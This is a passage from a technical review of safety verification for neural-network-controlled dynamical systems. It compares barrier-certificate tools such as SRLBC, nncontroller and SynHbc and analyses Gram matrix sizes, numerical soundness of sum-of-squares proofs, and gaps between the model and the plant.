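SRLBC solved all 12 systems and nncontroller solved eight. SRLBC also returned a result for the 12-variable quadcopter model after 54,314 seconds (about 15 hours), while nncontroller returned none. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor tool, and the largest system reported for it also has 12 variables.

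The difference in reach is the strongest result in the table, and the way nncontroller gets its training data plausibly explains it. That tool trains a controller network and a certificate network together on points from a grid over the state space, and penalises each point where a barrier condition fails. A logic solver then checks the trained pair. For a two-variable car model, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues used a grid of 256 by 256 points. The same spacing in six variables would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ points. SRLBC instead trains on simulated trajectories, which cover only the states that the system visits. On four systems, nncontroller failed even when Yang and colleagues tried networks with one to five hidden layers and 10 to 40 units per layer.

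The speed comparison is much less clear. On the eight systems that both tools solved, Yang and colleagues report averages of 91.58 seconds for SRLBC and 323.2 seconds for nncontroller, a ratio of about 3.5 (the times in their table give nncontroller an average of 319 seconds). But nncontroller was faster on five of the eight, and C8 alone accounts for 87% of nncontroller's total time. Without C8, the averages are 44 seconds for SRLBC and 48 for nncontroller.

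Random variation in training time could also be large. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues trained nncontroller five times on the same three-variable problem, and the runs took between 241 and 2,522 seconds, a spread that a table with one time per system cannot show.

It is also unclear how closely the two papers' problems match. Yang and colleagues credit C5 to the nncontroller paper, which has two three-variable systems. Training and verification together took about 2,110 seconds on average for one of these and 6,960 seconds for the other, compared with 32 seconds for C5. Different sets, settings or hardware could explain some of the gap. For example, the three-variable system that Yang and colleagues describe in detail has the same equations as one of those two, but its initial set is a ball of radius 1 instead of a box with sides of 0.4.

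### Where the time goes

SRLBC's times barely change between two and four variables, then grow by a factor of more than a thousand between four and twelve. Yang and colleagues give only total times, so we can't tell how much of this growth comes from training, building the polynomial, or solving the BMI. We can still work out how large the BMI must be by counting.

For a polynomial of degree 2d in N variables, the Gram matrix has one row for every monomial of degree up to d. *Exploiting Term Sparsity in Moment-SOS hierarchy for Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Schlosser and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of rows, or the order of the matrix, as the binomial coefficient C(N + d, d). If the certificate is quadratic and the plant and the controller's polynomial have degree at most three, then Ḃ has degree four, so d = 2. The variables are the states and the error ε, so N is one more than the number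 of states. The order is therefore C(5, 2) = 10 for two states and C(15, 2) = 105 for twelve.

A matrix of order 105 is manageable. It has 5,565 separate entries, about 100 times as many as a matrix of order 10. If every entry is an unknown and the equations are dense, one Newton step takes about a million times as many operations as it does for order 10. That is tens of billions of operations, which a desktop computer can do in seconds.

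The order of this matrix cannot explain all the times in the table. If the abstractions are cubic, the six-variable system C10 needs a matrix of order 120, because its certificate has degree four, while the nine-variable system C12 needs one of order 66. But C12 took 6.6 times as long as C10. The difference could come from training, extra rounds, or abstractions of another degree.

### Why the twelve-variable run cannot have used a full Bernstein polynomial

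According to the paper, SRLBC builds its abstraction from Bernstein polynomials. A Bernstein polynomial in n variables with degree three in each has total degree 3n, and constructing it requires the network's output at 4ⁿ grid points. The next table compares it with an ordinary cubic, which has total degree three. The certificate is quadratic in both cases.

| State variables | Gram matrix order, ordinary cubic | Network evaluations, Bernstein | Gram matrix order, Bernstein |
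|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 35 |
| 4 | 21 | 256 | 792 |
| 6 | 36 | 4,096 | 19,448 |
| 9 | 66 | 262,144 | 1,961,256 |
| 12 | 105 | 16,777,216 | 347,373,600 |

A computer can evaluate a network with 150 hidden units 16.8 million times in about a minute. But the resulting polynomial has degree 36, which leads to a matrix with 347 million rows, and no solver can handle one that large.

The smallest Bernstein polynomial that still depends on every variable has degree one in each. In twelve variables its total degree is 12, so Ḃ has degree 13. A sum of squares must have even degree, so d = 7 and the matrix has order C(20, 7) = 77,520. Storing one matrix of this size in double precision takes 48 gigabytes, or 24 if the solver keeps only half of it, and the computer in the experiments had 16. Removing monomials that cannot occur would reduce the order. In a favourable case, where only products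 of distinct variables remain, it falls to 5,812, but the matrix still has 17 million separate entries.

Degree one would not give a useful error bound anyway. For n variables on the unit box, the Bernstein formula bounds the error of a degree-one polynomial by (L/2)·√n, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The box has a diagonal of length √n, so the network's output varies by at most L·√n. A constant halfway between the highest and lowest outputs therefore has the same error bound, (L/2)·√n.

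So the twelve-variable run must have used a much smaller polynomial, such as a fit of low total degree. Yang and colleagues do not describe this polynomial or give the network's size, the error bound, the certificate or the number of rounds for the run. The run shows that the software can return an answer in twelve variables, but whether that answer proves anything about the network depends on how they bounded the polynomial's error.

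### Low-degree fits and less steep networks

Fitting a polynomial of low total degree is the most direct way to keep the matrices small. In twelve variables, a general cubic has 455 coefficients, compared with 16.8 million for the Bernstein polynomial of degree three per variable. Going below degree three often doesn't shrink the matrix in the derivative condition. If the plant is cubic, for example, Ḃ still has degree four and the matrix order stays at 105.

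The difficulty moves to the error bound, which needs something like the cell-by-cell check described earlier. If the cells are to add at most δ to the error, the formula of Huang and colleagues requires

L·w·√n / δ

cells along each axis, rounded up, where w is the length of the domain along that axis. Take L·w = 1 and δ = 0.1. Two variables then need 15 cells per axis, or 225 in all. Twelve variables need 35 per axis, and 35¹² is about 3.4 × 10¹⁸. At a billion evaluations per second, the check would take more than a century.

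Running times are already long in experiments with far fewer variables. In the runs that Huang and colleagues timed, their two-variable problems took between 128 and 3,184 seconds. Their four-variable problem took between 3,683 and 32,499 seconds, even though its initial box was at most 0.03 wide in any direction. They say their tool was slower than competing tools mainly because of the number of samples.

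Random sampling scales much better. With the settings used earlier for two variables (ϵ = 1%, η = 10⁻⁶), the PAC formula gives about 94,000 samples for a cubic in twelve variables. However, the resulting bound still cannot be used in a proof about the network.

Another option is to make the network less steep. Huang and colleagues did this for a pendulum on a cart, a system with four variables. They trained a new network to copy the outputs of the old one and added a penalty on the product of the layers' norms. The bound on L fell from 874.5 to 14.7, and the new controller performed about as well as the old one. The number of cells per axis is proportional to L, so in four variables the lower bound reduces the total number of cells by a factor of about 12 million. With the old network, the computed enclosures of the reachable states became useless by the tenth control step. With the new one,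 they were much tighter. SRLBC already retrains its controllers, so it could add the same penalty, and the proof would apply to the retrained network, as it does now.

### Sparsity

Many Gram matrices contain entries that can be set to zero in advance. For example, the Gram matrix of the polynomial x₁⁴ − x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴ from the introduction has rows for x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The entries that link x₁x₂ to the other two are zero because they would produce the terms x₁³x₂ and x₁x₂³, which the polynomial doesn't have. The matrix therefore splits into a block of order two and a single number. A solver needs much less computation for several small blocks than for one large matrix.

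In this example the split comes from a sign symmetry, since replacing x₁ with −x₁ leaves the polynomial unchanged. Wang, Schlosser and colleagues prove that such symmetries can be used in their problems without losing accuracy if the equations of motion and the constraint set share them. They also exploit term sparsity, which goes further. Their method draws a graph whose points are the monomials, and joins two of them if their product occurs in the problem or is a square. It then sets the entries for most other pairs to zero. This can exclude valid proofs, so the answer may be less accurate. Repeating the construction adds entries back, and with a suitable choice of graph the result eventually becomes as accurate as that of the full problem.

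They tested both ideas by computing an outer bound on the set of states from which a system stays in a box forever. The test systems were random, with few links between the variables. The times are in seconds:

| Variables | Degree | Full matrices | Sign symmetry | Term sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1,516 | 19.1 | 5.05 |
| 8 | 8 | 1,909 | 46.6 | 28.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 359 | 11.8 | 5.58 |
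| 12 | 6 | 2,272 | 130 | 76.5 |

Term sparsity weakened the bound by at most 6% for these four problems, but by 16% with twelve variables and degree four. On a fluid model with 16 variables, sign symmetry was on average five times faster than full matrices, and the fastest version of term sparsity was six times faster than sign symmetry. All the bounds for that model were within 4% of each other.

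These are convex problems without a neural network, and a trained controller tends to spoil both term sparsity and symmetry. A general cubic fit contains every possible term, which leaves little sparsity to exploit. The oscillator's plant keeps its form when x₁ and x₂ both change sign, but three degree-two terms in the printed cubic do not. Dropping them would increase the error by as much as 0.31, about three times the error B₀ allows. The two discs are not symmetric either.

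Schlosser and Korda use a different kind of sparsity in *Sparse decompositions of nonlinear dynamical systems and applications to moment-sum-of-squares relaxations* (2020). They split a system into smaller ones whose variables evolve independently of the rest. In a comparison by Wang, Schlosser and colleagues on a five-variable system, this cut the time from 271 seconds to 14 but raised the volume bound from 1.53 to 1.86. A controller that uses every state variable as an input also limits this method, because each variable it drives then depends on all the others. To keep the structure, a designer would have to restrict the network's inputs before training.

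### Splitting the domain

One can cut the domain into boxes and give each its own polynomial instead of raising the polynomial's degree. Halving a box's width halves the error bound given by the Bernstein formula, as does quadrupling the degree.

*Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2020) measured the effect on a discrete-time version of the textbook Van der Pol oscillator. The network's output ranged from −1 to 1.

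| Abstraction | Error bound |
|---|---|
| One polynomial, degree 3 per variable | 0.27 |
| One polynomial, degree 5 per variable | 0.169 |
| One polynomial, degree 7 per variable | 0.163 |
| Three pieces, degree 3 per variable | 0.102 |

They then searched for an invariant set inside the safe box. With a single polynomial of degree three, the error was so large that the solver returned an empty set. Degree seven gave a small set after 41 hours. The three pieces gave a larger one in about two hours.

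The same idea applies to barrier certificates. The certificate B is the same for every piece, and the solver imposes the derivative condition once per piece, using that piece's polynomial and error bound. This increases the number of matrices but not their size.

With two variables, splitting the domain into a few pieces improves the Bernstein formula's bound considerably. The bound depends on the longest side of each piece, so halving a cube-shaped domain along only one axis doesn't improve it. With twelve variables, halving every side produces 2¹² = 4,096 pieces, each with its own matrix of order 105 if the polynomials are cubic in total degree. Wang, Huang and Zhu name high-dimensional systems as the main limitation of their method, both for approximating the network and for computing the invariant set.

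## Checking the published proof: where the guarantee can fail

Yang and colleagues call their procedure sound, meaning that "a valid output from the verifier is provably correct", but one of their two published results for the oscillator does not meet that standard. As calculated earlier, the first certificate, B₀, is slightly negative on part of its published starting disc, so γ must be lowered from 0.8132 to 0.811. The procedure did not catch this error because the claim of soundness rests on assumptions that it never checks.

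### What has to be right

Much of the procedure can go wrong without invalidating the proof. As long as the final certificate is valid, it doesn't matter how good the training was or how the solver searched.

This is also why SRLBC can safely use a mesh when it shifts a certificate to fit the starting disc. The shifted polynomial may have the wrong sign between mesh points, which can lead to another round of training. But it only guides the retraining, and the verifier must then prove all three conditions at every state for a new certificate, so a bad shift cannot make an unsafe controller pass.

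The final proof does depend on six assumptions:

1. The three expressions are exactly sums of squares.
2. The network stays within μ of the polynomial at every state in the domain.
3. The differential equation describes the physical system exactly.
4. The controller updates its output continuously.
5. The hardware evaluates the network in exact arithmetic.
6. The trajectory stays in the domain.

### When a sum of squares is only approximate

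Solvers work with floating-point numbers, which carry about 16 digits. Most start from a positive semidefinite matrix Q for which zᵀQz does not match the polynomial p, then adjust Q until the coefficients of zᵀQz are close enough to those of p, typically within about 10⁻⁸ (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2017, *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*).

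A close match proves nothing by itself. Take

p = x₁⁴ − 2.000001·x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴.

The polynomial equals −0.000001 at (1, 1), so it is not a sum of squares. But (x₁² − x₂²)² matches each of its coefficients to within 0.000001, so a solver with that tolerance would accept the polynomial as a sum of squares.

The standard repair is to compare the mismatch with the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Let δ be the largest difference between a coefficient of p and the same coefficient of zᵀQz, and let s be the number of rows of Q. If every monomial of p occurs in zᵀQz, then p = zᵀ(Q + E)z for some correction matrix E whose entries are at most δ in absolute value. Adding E to Q lowers the smallest eigenvalue by at most sδ. So if the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least sδ, then Q + E is positive semidefinite and p is a sum of squares. This check doesn't require computing E.

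The polynomial x₁⁴ − x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴ from the introduction shows the test at work. Suppose a solver returns

```
[  1.000    0      −0.667 ]
[  0        0.333   0     ]
[ −0.667    0       1.000 ]
```

for the monomials x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The coefficient of x₁²x₂² comes out as 2·(−0.667) + 0.333 = −1.001 instead of −1, so δ = 0.001 and sδ = 0.003. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.333, more than a hundred times larger, and the polynomial passes. For the false example above, the matrix of (x₁² − x₂²)² has a smallest eigenvalue of 0, which is below sδ = 0.000003, and the test rightly rejects it.

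The test can also reject a correct decomposition. Both decompositions in the introduction, with c = −1 and c = −½, have a Gram matrix with an eigenvalue of 0, so the test rejects them if there is any rounding error. The best choice is c = −⅔, which makes the smallest eigenvalue ⅓.

If p is zero at some point, then zᵀQz = 0 there, so every positive semidefinite Q has a zero eigenvalue (unless all the monomials in z vanish at that point). The barrier conditions therefore need a margin. The constants ε₁ and ε₂ provide it in two of them, and a slight reduction in γ provides it in the other. However, the derivative condition allows no margin when λ = 0 and the domain contains an equilibrium (see the introduction). Monniaux and Corbineau developed a method for such problems, whose solution sets have no interior.

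Removing unnecessary monomials sometimes helps. The polynomial x² needs only the monomial x, and adding the monomial 1 puts a row of zeros in its Gram matrix. The algorithm in *Sieve-SDP* (2017) looks for redundant rows and columns and deletes them before the solver starts.

### Applying the test to the published certificate

With σ = 21.3, the first expression for B₀ is B₀ − 21.3·(γ − g). It is a quadratic, so its Gram matrix for the monomials 1, x₁ and x₂ has no free entries. At γ = 0.811 it is

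```
[  42.3667   −20.5468   10.7684 ]
[ −20.5468    16.7727    6.9042 ]
[  10.7684     6.9042   24.3453 ]
```

These decimals are exact. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if none of its principal minors is negative. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) uses this test, which requires only addition and multiplication. A principal minor is the determinant of the matrix left after deleting some or no rows and the matching columns. This matrix has seven, all positive, so the first condition holds exactly for γ = 0.811.

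With the published γ = 0.8132, the top left entry becomes 42.3198 and the smallest eigenvalue falls from 0.0015 to −0.009. No other σ can prove the claim, because B₀ equals −0.029 at (1.59, −0.897), which lies inside that disc. A computer can run this check in a fraction of a second.

A reader cannot run the same test on the derivative condition, because Yang and colleagues do not print its multipliers or Gram matrices. The reader can instead keep B₀ fixed and search for new multipliers, which is a convex problem.

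### Certificates that turned out to be false

Numerical errors do not always produce slivers a thousandth of a unit wide. Roux (2022), in a talk with the same title as the 2017 paper, shows a short program that repeats two steps: replace x₁ with x₁·x₂, then replace x₂ with −x₁. The starting states lie within 1.5 of the origin. A solver returned the polynomial

p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 5·10⁻⁷x₁⁴ − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5·10⁻⁷x₂⁴

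as proof that p ≥ 0 after every pass, and gave no warning. A hand calculation from (1.06, 1.06) refutes it: after three passes, p is about −2.4.

Barrier certificates have failed in the same way. Wang and colleagues' algebraic check rejected PENLAB's results for at least four systems. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, describe solver results in program verification as "often unreliable". *Sieve-SDP* identifies a class of problems on which solvers may return a "fake" solution with an arbitrarily small constraint violation, so tightening the solver's tolerance does not rule out such solutions.

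*Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* deletes monomials with very small coefficients from the solver's certificate. The paper reports that these monomials are usually the cause when a seemingly feasible solution has no valid decomposition. Deleting them changes the certificate, so the new one needs its own proof.

### Rounding to exact fractions

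Another repair replaces the floating-point solution with fractions that satisfy the identity exactly. Peyrl and Parrilo round the solver's matrix and then move it to the nearest matrix that reproduces the polynomial. In the example above, the entries −0.667 and 0.333 move to −⅔ and ⅓, which gives the exact identity

x₁⁴ − x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴ = (x₁² − ⅔x₂²)² + (5/9)x₂⁴ + ⅓x₁²x₂².

If the smallest eigenvalue is comfortably above zero, this small move keeps the matrix positive semidefinite.

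Kaltofen, Li, Yang and Zhi also handle matrices with a zero eigenvalue, where a small change to the entries can push that eigenvalue below zero. For (x₁² − x₂²)², the only valid value of the matrix entry c is −1, so a solver's −0.9999998 must be rounded to exactly −1. The method approximates all the entries at once by fractions with a limited common denominator. It can fail if the limit is too low, and it cannot work if the problem has only irrational solutions.

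Yang, Wu and Lin (2012), in *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Based on Bilinear SOS Representation*, apply these ideas to barrier certificates computed with PENBMI or by alternation. They round the multiplier of B first and keep it fixed, because the product of the two would otherwise make the coefficients of the identity nonlinear in the unknowns. They then refine the remaining unknowns with Newton's method, convert them to fractions, and check exactly that the matrices are positive semidefinite. They also state a condition under which the conversion must succeed, but its proof bounds a difference between eigenvalues by the square of the correct bound. This mistake is harmless because the matrices are still checked exactly at the end.

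On seven benchmarks with two or three variables, the whole computation took between 4 and 14 seconds. For the oscillator without control and with the small discs from 2004, it produced an exact quadratic certificate, while the convex version needed degree four. With an unsafe disc of radius 1, its certificate had degree four and the convex version's had degree six.

To motivate the method, Yang, Wu and Lin present a rounded certificate for the uncontrolled oscillator and name a point where it fails the derivative condition. The example is unconvincing because the printed polynomial has the opposite signs from those their conditions require. With the polynomial's signs reversed, the derivative at that point is about +3.9, which satisfies the condition.

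Zhengfeng Yang is the first author of both the 2012 and 2021 papers, but the 2021 algorithm has no exact recovery step. Adding one would make the first assumption unnecessary.

### Checking in floating point, and in a proof assistant

Calculating with exact fractions can be slow because their denominators may grow very large. Martin-Dorel and Roux instead use floating-point numbers and account for the rounding. To show that Q − sδI is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix, they try to write it as RᵀR with a triangular matrix R. If the matrix has a negative eigenvalue, this procedure, called Cholesky decomposition, fails because it requires the square root of a negative number. A theorem by Rump gives a small amount to subtract from the diagonal beforehand so that success in floating point guarantees success in exact arithmetic.

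The number of operations grows as s³. For a quadratic certificate in twelve variables with a cubic abstraction, the largest matrix has 105 rows and the check takes about a million operations, which is negligible compared with SRLBC's 15-hour run. Checking every principal minor instead would be infeasible, because a matrix of this size has about 4·10³¹ of them. If the mismatch is 10⁻⁸, the smallest eigenvalue only has to exceed about 10⁻⁶.

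Martin-Dorel and Roux also carried out the check inside Coq, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from a small set of logical rules. The solver runs outside Coq and its output is not trusted, so a solver error can prevent a proof but cannot create a false one. The Coq version usually took 10 to 50 times as long as an unverified version, mainly because it had to emulate floating-point hardware in software.

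Even so, it proved a problem with four variables and degree 12 in 502 seconds, which none of the rival tools did. The Gram matrix for a general polynomial of that size has 210 rows, twice as many as the one for the twelve-variable certificate, so size alone is no reason to leave such certificates unchecked.

Another option is to solve the whole problem with unlimited precision, but *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) reports that this works only for small problems. The paper instead uses an ordinary solver and then checks the result symbolically.

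### A budget for errors in the input

Even an exact certificate proves only a statement about equations. Several of the remaining assumptions concern the control input. The unknown error ε in the certificate condition can cover all of these, because the proof does not depend on where the error comes from. As calculated earlier, B₀ tolerates input errors up to about 0.107. The polynomial abstraction uses 0.05 of this, which leaves about 0.057 for other input errors.

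The 0.05 has to be a proven bound, not just the largest gap found at sampled states, and the published figure still lacks a proof. The cell-by-cell check described earlier could supply one. Under the same assumptions as before, using the spare tolerance to prove a bound of 0.1 instead of 0.05 reduces the number of cells from 6.5 million to about 180,000, but leaves almost no tolerance for other errors.

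**Sampling and holding.** A digital controller reads the state, computes an input and holds it until the next reading. The proof assumes that the input changes continuously with the state. Yang and colleagues' training algorithm holds the input fixed during each simulated step, so the controller in training differs slightly from the one in the proof.

Suppose the controller takes a reading every T units of time. By the end of a period, the state has moved by at most V·T, where V is its highest speed. If ℓ is the steepest slope of the polynomial p, the held input differs from p at the current state by at most

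μ + ℓ·V·T.

The network's slope does not appear, because the bound μ already holds when the reading is taken. In the oscillator's domain, ℓ is about 2.9 and V about 7.9. To keep ℓ·V·T below 0.057, T must be at most 0.0025, which means at least about 400 readings per unit of time.

This is a worst case over the whole square. Near (0.7, −0.894), where B₀ has little tolerance, the cubic's slope is only about 0.17 and the state moves at about 0.9, so a local calculation would allow much slower sampling. Any delay between the reading and the new input adds to T, and a sensor error of size e adds ℓ·e to the bound.

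Finite precision can break the guarantee, because the real network stores rounded weights and rounds every intermediate result. With 32-bit numbers, the effect is small. If the 20 weights of the output layer lie between −1 and 1, rounding them changes the output by at most about a millionth. With 8-bit weights, which small processors often use, each weight can be off by 0.0039. The output layer alone could contribute an error of 20 × 0.0039 = 0.078, which is more than the remaining budget.

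An engineer can bound the effect of rounding and add it to μ. *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming* (2015) addresses how to compute such bounds for programs. Alternatively, the engineer can retrain the network with the coarse weights and build the polynomial from that version. Rounding intermediate results still needs its own allowance, because it makes the output jump and a Lipschitz bound does not cover jumps.

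### When the plant differs from its model

Friction, mass and stiffness are never known exactly. In the oscillator, friction appears in the same equation as the input, so an error in the friction acts like a velocity-dependent input error. At (0.7, −0.894), the condition on B₀ allows an input error of 0.110. The abstraction error takes up 0.05 of this, which leaves 0.06. If the real friction is a fraction d below its modelled value, the effect at this point is the same as an input error of 0.894·d. The condition therefore fails if the real friction is more than about 6.7% below its modelled value.

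An engineer who knows the friction only to within 10% needs a different certificate. The friction term becomes −(1 + d)·x₂, where d is an additional variable. The inequality (0.1 + d)(0.1 − d) ≥ 0 describes the range of d and has its own multiplier, as the inequality for ε does. Prajna and Jadbabaie handled the uncertain constant in their original oscillator this way. The extra variable enlarges the Gram matrix and makes the search harder. For the derivative condition with a quadratic certificate, the matrix grows from 10 rows to 15 if the expression stays at degree four.

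The added variables cover only the kinds of error the engineer thought of. If the real spring's force depends on temperature and the equation has no term for this, the certificate does not cover the effect unless the range of some disturbance is wide enough to include it.

### Trajectories that leave the domain

Under Yang and colleagues' definition, a trajectory no longer counts once it has left the domain. An example from Yang, Wu and Lin shows how much this can exclude. The system is

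ẋ₁ = x₁ − x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ + x₂

on the square where both variables lie between 0 and 4. It starts with x₂ = 0 and x₁ between 2.5 and 3, and the unsafe set is x₁ ≤ 2. They prove it safe. The trajectory from (2.5, 0) is x₁ = 2.5eᵗ cos t, x₂ = 2.5eᵗ sin t. It leaves through the top of the square at t ≈ 0.8, and at t ≈ 1.37 it enters the unsafe set. The proof is correct, because in their framework the equations apply only inside the square. For a machine that keeps running, it would be little comfort.

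The neural oscillator has the same gap. The state (2.4, 0) lies inside the disc that B₀ covers, even after the correction to γ = 0.811. The spring and the first controller's cubic both push the weight outwards there. In numerical integration, the weight passes x₁ = 3 after about 0.7 units of time. The initial reward did not discourage this, because it was the distance to the unsafe disc, which grows as the weight escapes.

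To close the gap, one can treat the edge of the domain as unsafe. Trajectories are continuous, so it is enough for B to be negative on the four sides of the square. For the side x₁ = 3, the additional expression

−B − τ·(3 − x₁) − κ·(9 − x₂²) − ε₂

must be a sum of squares. Here κ is a sum of squares, while τ can be any polynomial, because 3 − x₁ is zero on that side. A certificate that passes all four tests keeps the system inside the domain forever.

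No such certificate can exist for the first controller and its published disc, because some trajectories leave the domain. To hold a weight released at rest from (2.6, 0), the outer end of the disc, a controller must push inwards with a force greater than 3.26. The first controller's cubic pushes outwards there with a force of 0.33. The engineer would have to retrain the controller with a penalty for leaving the domain, or accept a smaller set of starting states.

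In *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*, Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) apply this repair when they generate training data for a network that proposes certificates. They simulate the system, draw a region around the trajectories and declare everything outside it unsafe. If they find no certificate, they enlarge the region and try again, up to a set limit.

### A failed search does not show danger

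Soundness concerns cases where the verifier succeeds. A complete method would also succeed on every safe system, but Yang and colleagues say theirs is not complete. A safe system may have no certificate of the chosen form.

A failed search for a certificate can succeed after a small change to the problem, as it did for the system with the expanding spiral trajectories. Neither PENBMI nor alternation found a certificate for the whole unsafe set x₁ ≤ 2. Yang, Wu and Lin then split the set at x₂ = 0 and found a quadratic certificate for each part. Together, the two certificates prove as much as a single one would, since a trajectory that avoids both parts avoids the whole set.

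Stricter checking makes failures more common. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation*, note that their method can miss a certificate because it limits the degree or the common denominator, and that a certificate with rational coefficients may not exist. In Martin-Dorel and Roux's tests, every tool failed to prove one six-variable inequality that they know to be true. An engineer who adds disturbances, rounding margins and a barrier around the domain will lose some certificates that were valid for the simpler model.

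Proving that a controller is unsafe requires a trajectory that starts in the initial set and reaches the unsafe set. One can search for such a trajectory by simulation while the solver searches for a certificate. The worst-case simulation described earlier found none for the first oscillator controller.

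## Certificates proposed by a learned model and checked by a convex test

The bilinear problem becomes convex once B is fixed, because only the multipliers are then unknown. B can come from any source, including a neural network or a language model. Apart from the numerical errors described in the previous section, a wrong B fails the check instead of producing a false proof.

### Checking a fixed B

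Without abstraction error, the derivative condition for B₀, the published certificate for the first oscillator controller, needs a polynomial λ that makes Ḃ₀ − λB₀ positive throughout the domain. As shown earlier, λ must be negative at the origin and greater than 0.75 at (−1, −1). These requirements are linear inequalities in the coefficients of λ, and λ = −0.1 − ½x₁ − ½x₂ satisfies them. The condition must also hold at every other state in the domain, but B₀ has a known value at each one, so no products of unknowns appear. The multipliers for the domain and the error interval also enter linearly, so the whole condition is an LMI.

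When B is unknown, it appears in all three barrier conditions, so they must be solved together. Once B is fixed, the conditions share no unknowns, so a solver can handle each one separately, and a failure shows which condition is at fault. The saving is limited because the derivative condition is much larger than the other two. For a quadratic certificate in twelve variables, the conditions on ellipsoidal initial and unsafe sets need matrices with only 13 rows, while the derivative condition still needs the 105 rows calculated earlier for a cubic abstraction.

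A valid B can still fail the test if it needs multipliers of higher degree than the solver allows. In exact arithmetic, a failure means that no multipliers of the chosen degree work for this B. A failed BMI search, however, doesn't rule out a solution of the chosen degree, because a local solver may have missed it.

### Learning from failed candidates

*Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) presented SynNBC, a tool that pairs the convex test with a neural network that retrains on the states where its last candidate certificate failed. *Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to hybrid systems with a tool called SynHbc.

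The network in SynHbc outputs a polynomial, because its hidden units multiply weighted sums of the inputs instead of applying a sigmoid. Training uses points sampled from the initial set, the unsafe set and the domain, some deliberately close to the edges. A point adds to the training loss if the candidate violates the condition that applies there. Training also adjusts λ, but the convex test searches for a new λ, so errors in the learned one don't affect the test.

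The printed loss seems to contain a mistake. For points in the initial set, the loss is max(τ, −B), with τ = 0.01 in the worked example, so it stops penalising B once B rises above −0.01. Zhao and colleagues intend τ as a safety margin, which would require something like max(0, τ − B). The convex test detects any violation that remains after training.

If a candidate fails, SynHbc collects counterexamples in four steps:

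1. Find the state that violates a condition most, such as the initial state with the lowest B.
2. Find the nearest state where B = 0, and take the midpoint between the two.
3. Sample states around the midpoint and keep the ones that violate the condition.
4. Enclose these in the smallest possible ellipsoid and draw new training points from it.

The network then retrains on the enlarged sample, and the loop continues until a candidate passes or time runs out.

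Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this on the system

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂ − x₃, ẋ₂ = −x₁(x₃ + 1) − x₂, ẋ₃ = 0.76524x₁ − 4.7037x₃.

It starts in the unit ball and must stay out of a ball of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The first candidate, trained on 500 points per set, was wrong. At (−0.628, −0.613, −0.480), on the edge of the starting ball, the printed polynomial equals −1.70, although it should be nonnegative there. SynHbc drew 100 points from an ellipsoid around the fault and retrained. The next candidate was

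B = 6.786 + 1.616x₁ − 0.861x₂ − 0.676x₃ − 3.309x₁² − 1.737x₁x₂ + 0.012x₁x₃ − 2.670x₂² − 2.055x₂x₃ − 3.114x₃²,

which equals 2.33 at the same point and passed the test. Two of its conditions are easy to confirm by hand. On the unit ball, the linear terms can lower B by at most 1.96 and the quadratic terms by at most 4.57, so B is at least 0.25. A similar estimate shows that B is below −10 on the unsafe ball.

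The choice of counterexamples affects how many rounds SynHbc needs. On eight systems, it needed 55 rounds in total when it added only the worst counterexample each time, 40 with 100 points drawn at random around that counterexample, and 27 with 100 points from the ellipsoid.

*Learning Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (2024) points out that the loop of training and checking may never end, because an updated candidate need not be any closer to a valid one. Its method trains the network as usual and then adjusts only the last layer. With the other layers fixed, B is a weighted sum of known functions. If λ is also fixed, each counterexample gives a linear inequality in the weights, which permanently removes part of the remaining search space. SynHbc retrains all its weights and relies on a time limit to end the loop.

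### Results on 36 systems

Zhao and colleagues tested SynHbc on 10 hybrid and 26 continuous systems with 2 to 23 variables, and gave each tool up to an hour per system. FOSSIL, one of the tools they compared with SynHbc, also learns certificates from counterexamples but checks them with a logic solver.

| Tool | How it finds or checks B | Systems solved, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| SynHbc | Learned B, convex test | 34 |
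| FOSSIL | Learned B, logic solver | 17 |
| SOSTOOLS and YALMIP | LMI with fixed multipliers | 17 |
| PENBMI | BMI | 16 |
| SynNBC | Learned B, convex test | 13 |

PENBMI and the fixed multipliers solved 22 systems between them, and SynHbc solved the other 14. PENBMI ran out of time on all eight systems with nine or more variables, while SynHbc solved them all, the largest in 33 minutes.

SynHbc has no clear advantage in speed on smaller systems. PENBMI was faster on nine of the 14 systems that both solved. Fixed multipliers were faster than SynHbc on all 17 systems where they worked, including one with 15 variables (28 seconds against SynHbc's 80). However, Zhao and colleagues tried ten sets of multipliers and recorded the best result, so the times for fixed multipliers may leave out failed attempts. SynHbc averaged 12.9 seconds and FOSSIL 93.2 on the 16 systems that both solved, but a single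 system accounts for 84% of FOSSIL's total time, and FOSSIL was faster on nine of the 16.

The convex test becomes slow as the number of variables grows. The six largest systems all have cubic equations and quadratic certificates. Among them, the check took on average about 17 seconds per round with 13 variables and 660 seconds with 23. The order of the Gram matrix for the derivative condition rises from 105 to 300 over this range.

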